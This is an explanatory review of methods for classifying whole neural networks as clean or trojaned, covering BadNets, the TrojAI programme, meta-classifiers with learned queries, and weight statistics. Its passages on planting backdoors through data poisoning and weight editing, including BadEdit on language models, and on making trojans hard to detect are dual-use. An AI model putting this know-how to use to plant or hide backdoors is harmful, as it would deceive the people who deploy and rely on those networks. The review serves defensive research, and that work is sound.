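# Classifying whole neural networks as clean or trojaned: meta-classifiers and weight analysis

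## What does it mean to test a whole network for a trojan?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a small pattern, a word or some other feature the attacker chose, and then it produces the output the attacker wants. The name comes from ordinary computing, where a trojan is a malicious program inside something useful. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a computer with a trojan also keeps working well while the trojan runs in the background.

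A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The result is a file of numbers, billions of them in larger models, and reading it tells a person almost nothing about how the network will treat a new input. A trojan can therefore go unnoticed, so researchers have tried to automate the reading. They train a meta-classifier, which takes features of another network as input and outputs a score for how likely that network is to contain a trojan.

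### The sticker on the stop sign

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find U.S. traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They trained a second version with added copies of training images that had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. In these copies, stop signs were labelled as speed-limit signs. The second network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for the first, but it classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. When Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, the second network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

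A buyer would normally test such a network on held-out images and accept it if its accuracy reached an agreed threshold. Held-out images have no stickers on them, so the trojaned network passes. The drop in per-class accuracy on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, is a faint hint of the trojan, but a buyer has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojaned network does what the attacker wants, here 90.3%. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, measured a higher average rate, 99.65%, after putting small-patch trojans into networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On photographs without the trigger, these networks averaged 61.23% accuracy and clean networks averaged 61.34%.

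In a single-target attack, every triggered input gets the same label. An all-to-all attack permutes the labels instead. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits in which a few bright pixels in the corner made the network label each digit as the next one up, so a 3 was classified as a 4. That network made slightly fewer errors on clean digits than the clean network (0.48% against 0.50%) and gave the shifted label to more than 99% of the triggered digits. The distinction matters for detection because, as Xu and colleagues point out, some detectors look for a shortcut from all classes to one target label, and an all-to-all trojan has no such label. Some triggers are also conditional, working only on one class of object, at one place in the image, or in one colour.

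An attacker can plant a trojan in two main ways. The first is to poison the training data, as in the road-sign case, by adding the trigger to some training examples, changing their labels and training as usual. For the digits, it was enough to add the trigger to a tenth of the training images. The second is to change the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the U.S. government research programme TrojAI, describes BadEdit, which edits a language model's weights using only 15 clean text samples and their poisoned counterparts and often reaches an attack success rate near 100%. Jin and colleagues list further routes through software libraries and hardware. Those put the malicious part outside the trained weights, so a detector that examines only the network has little chance of finding it.

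Trojaned networks are harder to distinguish from merely bad ones than the sticker example suggests. If a network keeps misclassifying one kind of input, Reese and colleagues write, it can be hard to tell whether somebody planted the error or the training went wrong. Networks also learn shortcuts on their own, for instance from training photographs in which cows always stand on grass, and an attacker can exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one. False positives of this kind were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme. Its test team tried to limit them by making the test networks as accurate as possible and by hardening them against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to force an error. The label "trojaned" therefore describes how a network was made, which a detector has to infer from the trained network.

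### Why the buyer has to judge the network itself

Xu and colleagues distinguish three levels of detection. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Input-level detection examines individual inputs to an untrusted network and tries to recognise those that set off a trojan. Model-level detection, the subject here, classifies the whole network as trojaned or clean.

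Someone who buys or downloads a finished network usually has to test for trojans at the model level. They don't have the training data, and even a complete copy would not reveal an attack on the weights. They also don't know the attacker's trigger, so they cannot test for it. An input-level check can run once the network is in use, but it catches a trojan only when a triggered input arrives and the attack is already under way. TrojAI chose the model level for similar reasons. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt somebody else's model, and know little or nothing about how it was made.

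Training a replacement is often not an option either. Xu and colleagues gave their hypothetical defender 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the attacker half of them. The defender's own clean networks reached 39% accuracy, while the networks offered to the defender reached 61%. Retraining part of a suspect network also doesn't reliably clean it. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned U.S. sign network, kept its early layers, and retrained the final ones on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A clean U.S. network retrained the same way scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on images with the trigger.

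The detection methods a defender can use depend on their access to the network. With black-box access, a defender can send inputs to the network and see its outputs, which in this literature are normally a probability for each class. A customer who rents a model over the internet has this kind of access. White-box access adds the network's structure and weights, which a customer has after downloading the model file. Weight analysis, which detects trojans from the parameters alone without running the network on any input, needs white-box access.

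### The common recipe

Most of the detectors in the following sections follow one procedure, which Xu and colleagues set out in general form:

1. Collect reference models (also known as shadow models), which are networks with known labels. The defender often has to train them and plant trojans in about half on purpose; how many it takes, and at what cost, varies a great deal between methods.
2. Turn each network into a list of numbers of fixed length, its features. These can be the network's outputs on a small set of inputs, which some methods learn along with the classifier. They can also be statistics of the weights, or the weights themselves.
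3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
4. Compute the same features for the unknown network and feed them to the classifier, which returns a trojan score.

The reference models are pairs (f₁, b₁), …, (fₘ, bₘ), where fᵢ is a network and bᵢ is 1 if it contains a trojan and 0 if not. A feature function F turns each network into a vector F(fᵢ), and the meta-classifier learns to predict bᵢ from F(fᵢ). This is ordinary supervised learning, except that each training example is an entire network. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of about three thousand numbers, while a network that classifies such photographs can have millions of weights, and there are rarely more than a few thousand reference networks to learn from. Much of the skill is therefore in designing F.

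The procedure needs no theory of what a trojan looks like inside a network, so the defender does not have to guess the trigger. But without such a theory, the classifier will use any regular difference between the two groups of reference models, including accidental ones such as longer training for the trojaned half. Those accidental differences may be missing from the network the defender wants to check.

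The main alternative is trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger itself and usually needs no reference models. For each possible target label, an optimiser looks for a change to the input that pushes the network towards that label. If an unusually small change works, that is evidence of a trojan. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it takes far more computation than weight analysis.

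### How to read a detector's score

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three clean networks the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three trojaned networks 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The trojaned network has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100, so this result would appear as 89.

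AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the same example, a defender who flags every network scoring above 0.5 classifies four of the six correctly, because one clean network scores above 0.5 and one trojaned network scores below it. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but the defender still has to find it.

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a detector gave to the correct label. It penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. Teams responded by putting considerable effort into calibrating their probabilities and clipping extreme ones, and the programme eventually made AUC its primary measure.

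AUC also does not reflect how rare trojans are. About half of the networks in the standard test collections contain one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, it flags 450 trojaned networks and 25 clean ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are trojaned, it flags 9 trojaned networks and about 50 clean ones, so most of its alarms are false.

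### Where the test networks come from

Many of the results in this field come from two collections of networks. The larger was built for TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, announced in 2019 and started in 2020; the final report is dated January 2026. The programme ran in rounds, which papers often cite by number, beginning with image classifiers and moving on to language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, near the end, large language models. The test team, led by the U.S. standards institute NIST, built 19,264 networks, roughly half of them trojaned. In a typical detection round, it published some of these with labels for training and withheld the rest. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the withheld networks. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution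 Samples* (2025) notes that each network came with a small set of clean examples from its training data, which helps some methods.

The other collection comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), its detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, for four standard image datasets. The organisers deliberately made the trojans hard to find by fine-tuning them into clean networks, with a penalty that kept the result similar to a clean network. On the competition's website, they framed the question as how hard it is to detect hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden". Participants could not train extra trojaned networks, a rule meant to stop teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage.

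The challenge was small: *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts at most 18 teams in the detection track. Its 2023 edition set a different task, recovering a thousand triggers from a single language model. Researchers still use the 2022 networks, but according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the organisers released labels only for the training part, 250 networks per dataset. That paper therefore tested its detector on held-out tenths of those 250, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the official test set.

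Researchers made every trojan in both collections. Reese and colleagues report that trials of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories have so far found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they warn that this does not guarantee safety. The warning is fair, because they also report that weight analysis works best on small models when a reference set is available and performs much worse on large, complex models.

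## How can a few learned inputs tell a trojaned network from a clean one?

Planting a trojan changes a network's weights, which may also change its outputs on inputs that don't contain the trigger. Two papers from 2019 build detectors on this idea. In both, the defender feeds a network a handful of artificial inputs, called the query set, and classifies the network from its outputs. The defender learns these inputs beforehand by training on reference models. Xu and colleagues call their method Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues name their inputs after the litmus test.

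### Planting trojans at random

MNTD needs trojaned reference models, and the defender doesn't know which trojan the attacker used. Xu and colleagues therefore plant many different ones at random, which they call jumbo learning. They describe a trojan as a change to a training input x with label y:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

y′ = yₜ

The mask m is 1 at the pixels where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The pattern t holds the trigger's pixel values, and the transparency α sets how much of the original image shows through. The attacker's target label is yₜ. If a pixel inside the mask has value 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 1.0, then with α = 0 the pixel becomes 1.0, as if a sticker covered it. With α = 0.9 it becomes 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a faint tint. Xu and colleagues call an opaque trigger a modification attack and a faint one spread over the whole image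 a blending attack. The formula also works for sound, where the mask selects a stretch of time.

For each trojaned reference model, the defender draws m, t, α, yₜ and a poisoning ratio p at random. They copy a fraction p of the training examples, alter the copies, add them to the data and train a network on the combined set. For the image tasks, the mask covered the whole image one time in five, with α between 0.8 and 0.95. Otherwise it was a randomly placed square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels. These squares were opaque in a quarter of cases and had α between 0.5 and 0.8 in the rest. The ratio p ranged from 5% to 50%. The clean reference models differed only in their random starting weights.

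Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't cover every trojan. It always assigns one fixed target label, for example, so no reference model contains an all-to-all trojan. They suggest that a defender who learns of a new kind of trojan can add it to the random draw.

### Ten queries, a hundred numbers

To turn a network f into features, Xu and colleagues run k queries through it and join the outputs into one vector:

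R(f) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(xₖ)]

For a network with c classes and k queries, this vector has c · k entries. The experiments used ten queries, so a ten-class network is represented by 100 numbers, however many weights it has. A small meta-classifier with two fully connected layers turns these numbers into a single trojan score.

The queries start out as random noise. The defender could leave them that way and train only the meta-classifier, and Xu and colleagues report that this works tolerably well. But trojaned and clean networks behave alike on most inputs, so random queries waste much of the hundred numbers. Query tuning adjusts the queries together with the meta-classifier's parameters θ to minimise

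Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the label of reference model fᵢ and L is the cross-entropy between that label and the meta-classifier's output.

In each tuning step, the defender runs the queries through a reference model, joins the outputs, computes the meta-classifier's score and compares it with the label. Backpropagation through the meta-classifier and the reference model then gives the direction in which to change each query pixel to reduce the error. The defender updates the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters θ, but not the reference model's weights. When Xu and colleagues skipped the tuning, AUC fell by as much as 30%.

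MNTD learns its queries by backpropagation, which needs a network's weights. The gradients pass only through the reference models, which the defender trained, so MNTD can work with black-box access to the suspect network. That network only has to process the ten finished queries and return its class probabilities. Because the queries aren't tuned to the suspect network, they help only if it responds to them much as the reference models did.

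Text is an exception. Gradients can't shift a word by a small amount, so Xu and colleagues tuned the queries as word embeddings, the vectors that a language network first converts words into. They fed the tuned vectors straight into the suspect network, which requires access to its embedding layer. A customer who can only type in words doesn't have that access.

### How well MNTD scored

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), spoken commands, household and business electricity records, and film reviews. For each kind of attack, they built 256 trojaned networks and compared them with 256 clean ones. They also ran four existing methods. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data. STRIP blends an input with others and checks whether the network stays confident,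 as it would if a trigger survived the blending. The table gives AUC times 100.

| Task and attack | MNTD | MNTD, one-class | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, modification | 99.77 | 61.63 | 73.27 | 92.43 | 56.08 | 85.06 |
| Digits, blending | 99.99 | ≤50 | 78.61 | 89.94 | ≤50 | 66.11 |
| Photographs, modification | 91.95 | 63.99 | 85.99 | 53.71 | 88.37 | 85.55 |
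| Photographs, blending | 95.45 | 73.77 | 74.62 | 57.23 | 58.64 | 81.45 |
| Speech, modification | 99.90 | 87.45 | 79.69 | 91.21 | ≤50 | 89.84 |
| Speech, blending | 99.83 | 85.91 | 82.86 | 96.68 | ≤50 | 85.94 |
| Electricity, modification | 98.10 | 94.36 | 56.14 | n/a | 56.50 | ≤50 |
| Electricity, blending | 99.98 | 99.98 | 93.48 | n/a | ≤50 | ≤50 |
| Film reviews, added words | 89.23 | ≤50 | 88.26 | n/a | 95.70 | n/a |

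MNTD averages just over 97 and has the best score on every task except film reviews, where Spectral Signatures scores 95.70 and MNTD scores 89.23. Unlike MNTD, though, Spectral Signatures needs the poisoned training data. The comparison with the other methods is rough, partly because Spectral Signatures and STRIP were not designed to classify whole networks. Xu and colleagues adapted them by averaging their scores over the training examples, and say it would be unfair to conclude from the table that these methods don't work. Neural Cleanse gives the fairest comparison because it also tests finished networks, but it needs at least three classes, so it can't be run on the electricity and review tasks.

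The one-class column shows what happens without trojaned reference models. Here the defender trains only clean ones and flags whatever looks different from them. The training goal is to minimise

½ · ‖θ‖ + (1/ν) · averageᵢ max(0, ρ − META(R(fᵢ); θ)) − ρ

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the meta-classifier's weights. The last term pushes the threshold ρ up, while the middle term penalises any clean reference model that scores below it. The constant ν sets the weight of that penalty. A suspect network that scores far below ρ is unlike the clean ones.

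This variant matches full MNTD on blended triggers in the electricity data but does no better than guessing on blended triggers in digits and on film reviews. Xu and colleagues do not determine why. One plausible cause is that they trained the reference models on 2% of the data and the suspect networks on 50%, so a clean suspect also differs from the clean references. A one-class detector cannot learn which differences come from a trojan and which come from having more data. The tuned queries are consistent with this explanation. On digits, the queries from one-class training looked broad and digit-like, as if selected to describe ordinary networks, while those from jumbo learning concentrated on small local patterns.

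### Litmus patterns

Kolouri and colleagues optimise M input images z₁, …, z_M and a classifier h together:

minimise Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ · Σⱼ R(zⱼ)

Here cₙ is the label of reference model fₙ, and fₙ(z) is its logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The function g combines the outputs for the different patterns. Joining them end to end worked at least as well as averaging them or taking the maximum. The classifier h is a single softmax layer, which weights and sums the joined logits.

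The penalty R is the total variation of the image, roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours patterns with smooth areas over pixel-level speckle, and λ sets its strength. Kolouri and colleagues also wanted the patterns to work on networks unlike the reference models. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of each reference model during training so that every model stands in for many slightly different ones, much as shifted and rotated copies add variety to a set of training photographs. They don't report how much the penalty or the dropout contributed separately.

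Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each of four image datasets, half of them trojaned. Each trojan made the network classify images from one source class as one target class whenever a small patch was present. They made 20 patches by hand, using ten for the reference models and the other ten for the test networks. They compared their method with two others. One trained the same kind of classifier on the networks' outputs for random noise images, and the other was a version of Neural Cleanse that they gave the size of the trigger. The table lists AUC for one, five and ten inputs.

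| Networks | Noise: 1 / 5 / 10 | Neural Cleanse version | Litmus patterns: 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-type | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.90 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-type | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.58 | n/a | 0.55 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
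| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.61 / 0.50 / 0.54 | n/a | 0.86 / 0.94 / 0.92 |

With five or ten learned patterns, the method clearly beats noise images on every dataset, but with one pattern it often doesn't. On digits, a single learned pattern and a single noise image both score 0.94, and on the ResNet-type traffic-sign networks both are at chance. So on most of these datasets the detector depends on combining several patterns.

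On MNIST, a single random image, with only the classifier trained, separates trojaned from clean networks as well as the Neural Cleanse version does. Adding more random images lowers the score, probably because each one adds ten numbers for the classifier to fit while the set of reference models stays the same. On the other datasets, random images score between 0.50 and 0.68, so testing a detector on MNIST alone could wrongly suggest that the choice of inputs hardly matters.

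### The two methods compared

MNTD and litmus patterns share a core, a few inputs and a classifier trained together through the reference models. They differ in the details.

| | MNTD | Litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trojans in the reference models | random mask, pattern, transparency and target | ten hand-made patches, random source and target class |
| Images the trigger affects | any class | one source class |
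| Data for the reference models | a small separate set | the same dataset as for the test networks |
| Outputs used | class probabilities | logits |
| Classifier | two-layer network | one softmax layer |
| Measures against overfitting | variety among the trojans | total-variation penalty, dropout |
| Kinds of data | images, sound, tables, text | images |

The scores in the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable. Kolouri and colleagues trained their reference and test networks in the same way and with equally good data, so the two groups differed mainly in the patches. MNTD's reference models were much weaker than the networks it was tested on. On CIFAR-10, that probably explains part of the gap between MNTD's 92 to 95 and the perfect score of ten litmus patterns. However, MNTD's test trojans came from nearly the same random distribution as its reference trojans, while Kolouri and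 colleagues tested on ten patches that were not used to learn their patterns.

### Do the patterns contain the triggers?

Kolouri and colleagues' explanation is that an image classifier learns combinations of features and largely ignores where in the image they appear. In their account, a trojaned network has learned the trigger as a key feature of the target class. During optimisation, each litmus pattern becomes a collage of many kinds of trigger, so a network trained on some trigger will probably respond to the pattern.

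Several results fit the idea that learned inputs work by resembling triggers. Xu and colleagues found small local patterns in the queries they had tuned on small local triggers. The gains from tuning also make sense, since noise is unlikely to contain anything resembling a trigger. Kolouri and colleagues weakened the trojans by cutting the ratio of poisoned to clean digit images from 50% to 1% in steps. Detection stayed above 95% with five litmus patterns but fell to almost 60% with five noise images. Heavy poisoning seems to change a digit network so broadly that almost any input reveals it, while light poisoning seems to cause a narrower change that only a well-chosen input reveals.

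The explanation also has gaps. The test patches were new, so the patterns can't contain those exact patches, and at best they contain features that similar patches share. Kolouri and colleagues trained their trojans to work only on the source class, so a network should need features of that class as well as the trigger before it changes its answer. A collage of triggers alone shouldn't be enough, unless the network learned a looser rule than the attacker intended. MNTD also detects all-to-all trojans, in which no single class takes over when the trigger appears.

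Neither paper reports testing directly whether a learned pattern raises the score of the class the attacker chose. The safer reading is that the queries elicit some regular difference between the two groups of reference models, and that the queries' resemblance to the trigger is one likely source of it.

### White noise at the right strength

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, give a different account of how random inputs could expose a trojan. They gradually added noise to images and tracked the outputs of a small four-class network. The noise changed little in a clean network, but in a trojaned one it made the predictions drift towards the target class, which they call a "sink". Their analysis predicts no average drift under very weak noise, so the effect must come from the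 network's non-linear response to stronger noise.

They turned this into a score that uses no learned inputs. The score is the share of noise images, at strength σ, for which the network gives some class a probability above a threshold γ, such as 0.95. They call the plot of the score against σ a titration curve, after the chemical procedure. Pure white noise gave nearly the same curves as noise added to real images, so the method needs no data or reference models.

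For one large CIFAR-10 network (a WideResNet), the clean version was confident on 0.4% of the noise images, while five versions with a patch trigger were confident on 96.0% to 99.9%. The gap was smaller for the digit networks, at 11% for the clean network and 66% to 97% for the trojaned ones. One trojaned network of another type was confident on only 43.6%, against 0.3% for its clean counterpart. With watermark triggers, which spread over the image, every trojaned network was confident on 100%.

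These results seem to contradict Kolouri and colleagues, who found noise of little use on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because the two groups used the outputs differently. The target class varies from one trojaned network to the next, so the logit that noise pushes up varies too. A single softmax layer gives each logit a fixed weight, so it can't detect that one logit is unusually high regardless of which class it belongs to. Erichson and colleagues use the highest probability, which doesn't depend on which class is the target. Their trojans also worked on images of every class, which should pull noise toward the target class more strongly than a trojan tied to one source class.

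The evidence is thin, however. The tables cover 35 trojaned networks but only five clean ones, one for each combination of network and dataset. Erichson and colleagues also chose σ by looking at the curves for a value where clean and trojaned networks were far apart. Their choices ranged from 3 to 100, and a defender with one suspect network would not have both curves to compare. They also found that a clean network becomes confident on noise early in training and loses that confidence as training continues, so a partly trained clean network could look trojaned.

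### Inputs made for each suspect network

MNTD and the litmus patterns give every network the same inputs, whereas Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, compute a new input for each suspect network. They first built Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them trojaned. It covers 47 trigger shapes, some colour filters, several architectures and several ways of changing the labels. They then looked for properties that trojans alter.

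One candidate was the margin, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest point at which the network changes its label. On digits, trojans with a single target label reduced it from 1.06 to 0.85. On CIFAR-10 they reduced it only from 0.92 to 0.89, and trojans that gave each class its own wrong label raised it to 0.97. So the margin alone doesn't separate trojaned networks from clean ones.

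The direction of the nearest label change was more useful. Edraki and colleagues computed the smallest change that flips the label of each of many clean images and stacked these changes into a matrix. They then examined its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. In the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the values fell off faster for trojaned networks with one target label or a separate wrong label per class than for clean networks. The smallest changes in these trojaned networks pointed in more similar directions, so one change can push many different images over the decision boundary.

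The detector builds such a change for the suspect network. It takes a batch of clean images, 40 per class, and finds the step that moves each one towards its nearest decision boundary. It scales the steps to equal length, adds them up and scales the sum to a fixed size. It repeats this until the network mislabels more than half the batch, or for at most ten rounds. The detector then adds the change to all the remaining clean images and classifies the network as trojaned if it mislabels at least half of them. The method needs white-box access and some labelled clean images but no reference models, although Edraki and colleagues chose the size of the change for each kind of dataset.

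The method's accuracy was 98.7% on the CIFAR-10 networks and 86.4% on digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its accuracy was 85.3%, and it missed more than a quarter of the trojaned networks. On the image networks from the first three TrojAI rounds, its accuracy was 85.0%, 83.4% and 73.0%.

Edraki and colleagues also re-ran the two learned-query methods on the same networks. On their CIFAR-10 collection, with 80% of the networks used for training and the rest for testing, litmus patterns reached 68.6% accuracy. MNTD reached 64.2% in its original black-box form and 92.5% in a version with white-box access. On the three TrojAI rounds, litmus patterns scored 62.5%, 56.9% and 54.0%, and MNTD scored 65.1%, 57.5% and 49.0%. Guessing would score 50%, because half the networks were trojaned.

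A team has less reason to tune rival detectors well than its own, and the CIFAR-10 test gave MNTD far fewer reference models than the 4,096 Xu and colleagues had used. But Edraki and colleagues implemented the litmus patterns well enough to score 96.5% on the Tiny-ImageNet networks that Kolouri and colleagues had published. They attribute the drop to the mixture of architectures in Odysseus. The near-perfect scores in the original papers thus come partly from collections of very similar networks, and a defender shouldn't expect them on a mixed collection.

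The later method in *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) still uses reference models but fits a visual prompt, a modification of the input images, to each network. The defender learns the prompts for the clean and trojaned reference models by ordinary backpropagation. The defender has only black-box access to the suspect network, so an evolutionary search finds its prompt from the outputs alone. The defender then runs a set of query images through each prompted network, joins the outputs and trains a meta-classifier on them, as in MNTD. This method adapts the inputs to the suspect, unlike MNTD's fixed queries, but the defender has to query the suspect many more times.

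### Learned probes since 2024

Researchers outside trojan detection have adopted the same idea to predict other facts about a network, such as its accuracy or its training data. They call the field weight-space learning and the queries probes. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) explains one advantage of probes over reading weights directly. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight file but not its outputs, so the reordering doesn't affect a classifier that works from outputs.

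Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, tested whether learning the probes helps. In one test, a classifier had to identify the kind of clothing in a Fashion-MNIST picture from a small network that stored the picture. It reached 80.8% accuracy with 128 learned probes and 85.6% with 128 random ones. Learned and random probes did about equally well at predicting the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks. They suspect overfitting, since each probe has many free pixels and the learned ones look like the speckle of adversarial examples.

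Their remedy, ProbeGen, limits that freedom. Each probe pᵢ has its own short code zᵢ, which a shared generator network G turns into an input, pᵢ = G(zᵢ). The generator has several layers but no non-linear functions between them, and for images it uses convolutional layers, which favour local structure. With 128 probes, accuracy on the clothing task rose from 80.8% to 87.7%. For predicting the accuracy of varied CIFAR-10 networks, Kendall's τ (1 when two rankings agree fully, around 0 when they are unrelated) rose from 0.889 to 0.932. Sixteen generated probes did better on that task than 128 plain ones.

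Kahana and colleagues did not test ProbeGen on trojans. Their finding about random probes probably doesn't apply to them, since five or ten litmus patterns clearly beat the same number of noise images on all four of Kolouri and colleagues' datasets. A network's general accuracy affects its outputs on almost any input, while a trojan is a much narrower feature. Their finding about overfitting is more likely to apply, because trojan detectors rarely have more than a few thousand reference models and both 2019 methods adjust every pixel freely. The total-variation penalty on litmus patterns is a milder version of ProbeGen's remedy for overfitting.

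They found that a classifier still reached a τ of 0.877 when it received only the entropy of the network's prediction on each probe, which measures how unsure the prediction is. This result recalls Erichson and colleagues' confidence score. They also point out that the outputs must mean the same thing in every network, a limit that applies equally to MNTD and litmus patterns. If two networks have different classes, or the same classes in a different order, their joined output vectors can't be compared.

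Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for networks built from analytic functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes identifies the function exactly, where q is the number of parameters. For a network with a million weights, that is about two million probes, whereas MNTD uses ten. A trojan detector has an easier job, since it only has to sort networks into two groups, but ten probes still leave most of the function unseen.

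No fixed, finite set of inputs can catch every possible trojan in a ReLU network. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the image classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested use it. For any finite list of probes, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks that agree on all of them. Each network's output is zero everywhere except in a small interval between probes. A trojan is similar, since it changes the output only on inputs that the defender is unlikely to try. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces trojans like this, and the results on digits and photographs suggest that it usually leaves wider traces.

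Sarangi and colleagues also prove a weaker, positive result for ReLU networks. With enough randomly sampled probes, any network that agrees with the target on all of them is probably close to it on average over the distribution the probes came from. This is less reassuring for trojans than for accuracy, because triggered inputs are rare under any natural distribution, and two networks can be very close on average but differ completely on triggered inputs.

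Recording the hidden layers as well as the final output reduces the number of probes needed. For fully connected networks with suitable activation functions, Sarangi and colleagues show that slightly more probes than there are neurons in the widest layer are enough for almost all settings of the weights. Their HiddenProbe model, which reads all the intermediate values, outperformed earlier probing methods on several standard benchmarks. *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes ProbeX, which sends its learned probes through a single hidden layer's weight matrix instead of the whole network. Both methods need white-box access.

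## Which statistics of the weights change when a trojan is trained in?

With white-box access, a defender can look for a trojan in the weights without querying the network. A network has too many weights to compare one by one, so most of these detectors first summarise them, such as by averages or norms, and then check whether the summary looks like that of a clean network. The simplest method computes one average per class, using only the last layer's weights.

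### One row of the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of d numbers, the features z, and the last layer multiplies row Wᵢ by z to get the score of class i. In most classifiers the features come out of a ReLU, so none is negative.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what poisoned examples do to these rows. One training step changes row i as follows:

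Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η · average[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · z]

Here yᵢ is 1 for examples with label i and 0 for all others, ŷᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, and η is the step size. Since ŷᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the factor in front of z is positive only for examples with label i, so each row adds features from its own class and subtracts features from the others. Poisoned examples come from every class but all carry the target label, so the target's row adds features from every class. The features are never negative, so the average weight in that row should be higher than in the other rows.

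The argument assumes that the trigger works on all classes and leaves most features of the original object intact, as a small sticker would.

The detector averages each row and sorts the averages. It then computes the statistic of Dixon's Q test, an old test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

A made-up network with eight classes has row averages of −0.021, −0.018, −0.016, −0.015, −0.013, −0.012, −0.010 and 0.014. The gap between the two largest averages is 0.024 and the range is 0.035, so Q = 0.024/0.035 = 0.69. The standard limit for eight values at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the test flags the network as trojaned, with the last class as the target. If the last average were −0.007, Q would be 0.003/0.014 = 0.21, and the test would not flag the network.

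Fields and colleagues tested this on 676 TrojAI image classifiers from seven architecture families, 174 of them trojaned. Some triggers were small coloured polygons and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole image. Each row of the table corresponds to a different threshold on Q.

| Trigger | Clean networks flagged | Trojaned networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
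| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The paper's main result, 98% detection with under 4% false alarms, holds only for polygon triggers. For filter triggers, the text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false alarms, but the table gives 16.3%. Filters should be harder to detect because they change every feature and affect each image differently. Fields and colleagues also varied the threshold on the same networks they were testing, so a defender who has to fix a threshold in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

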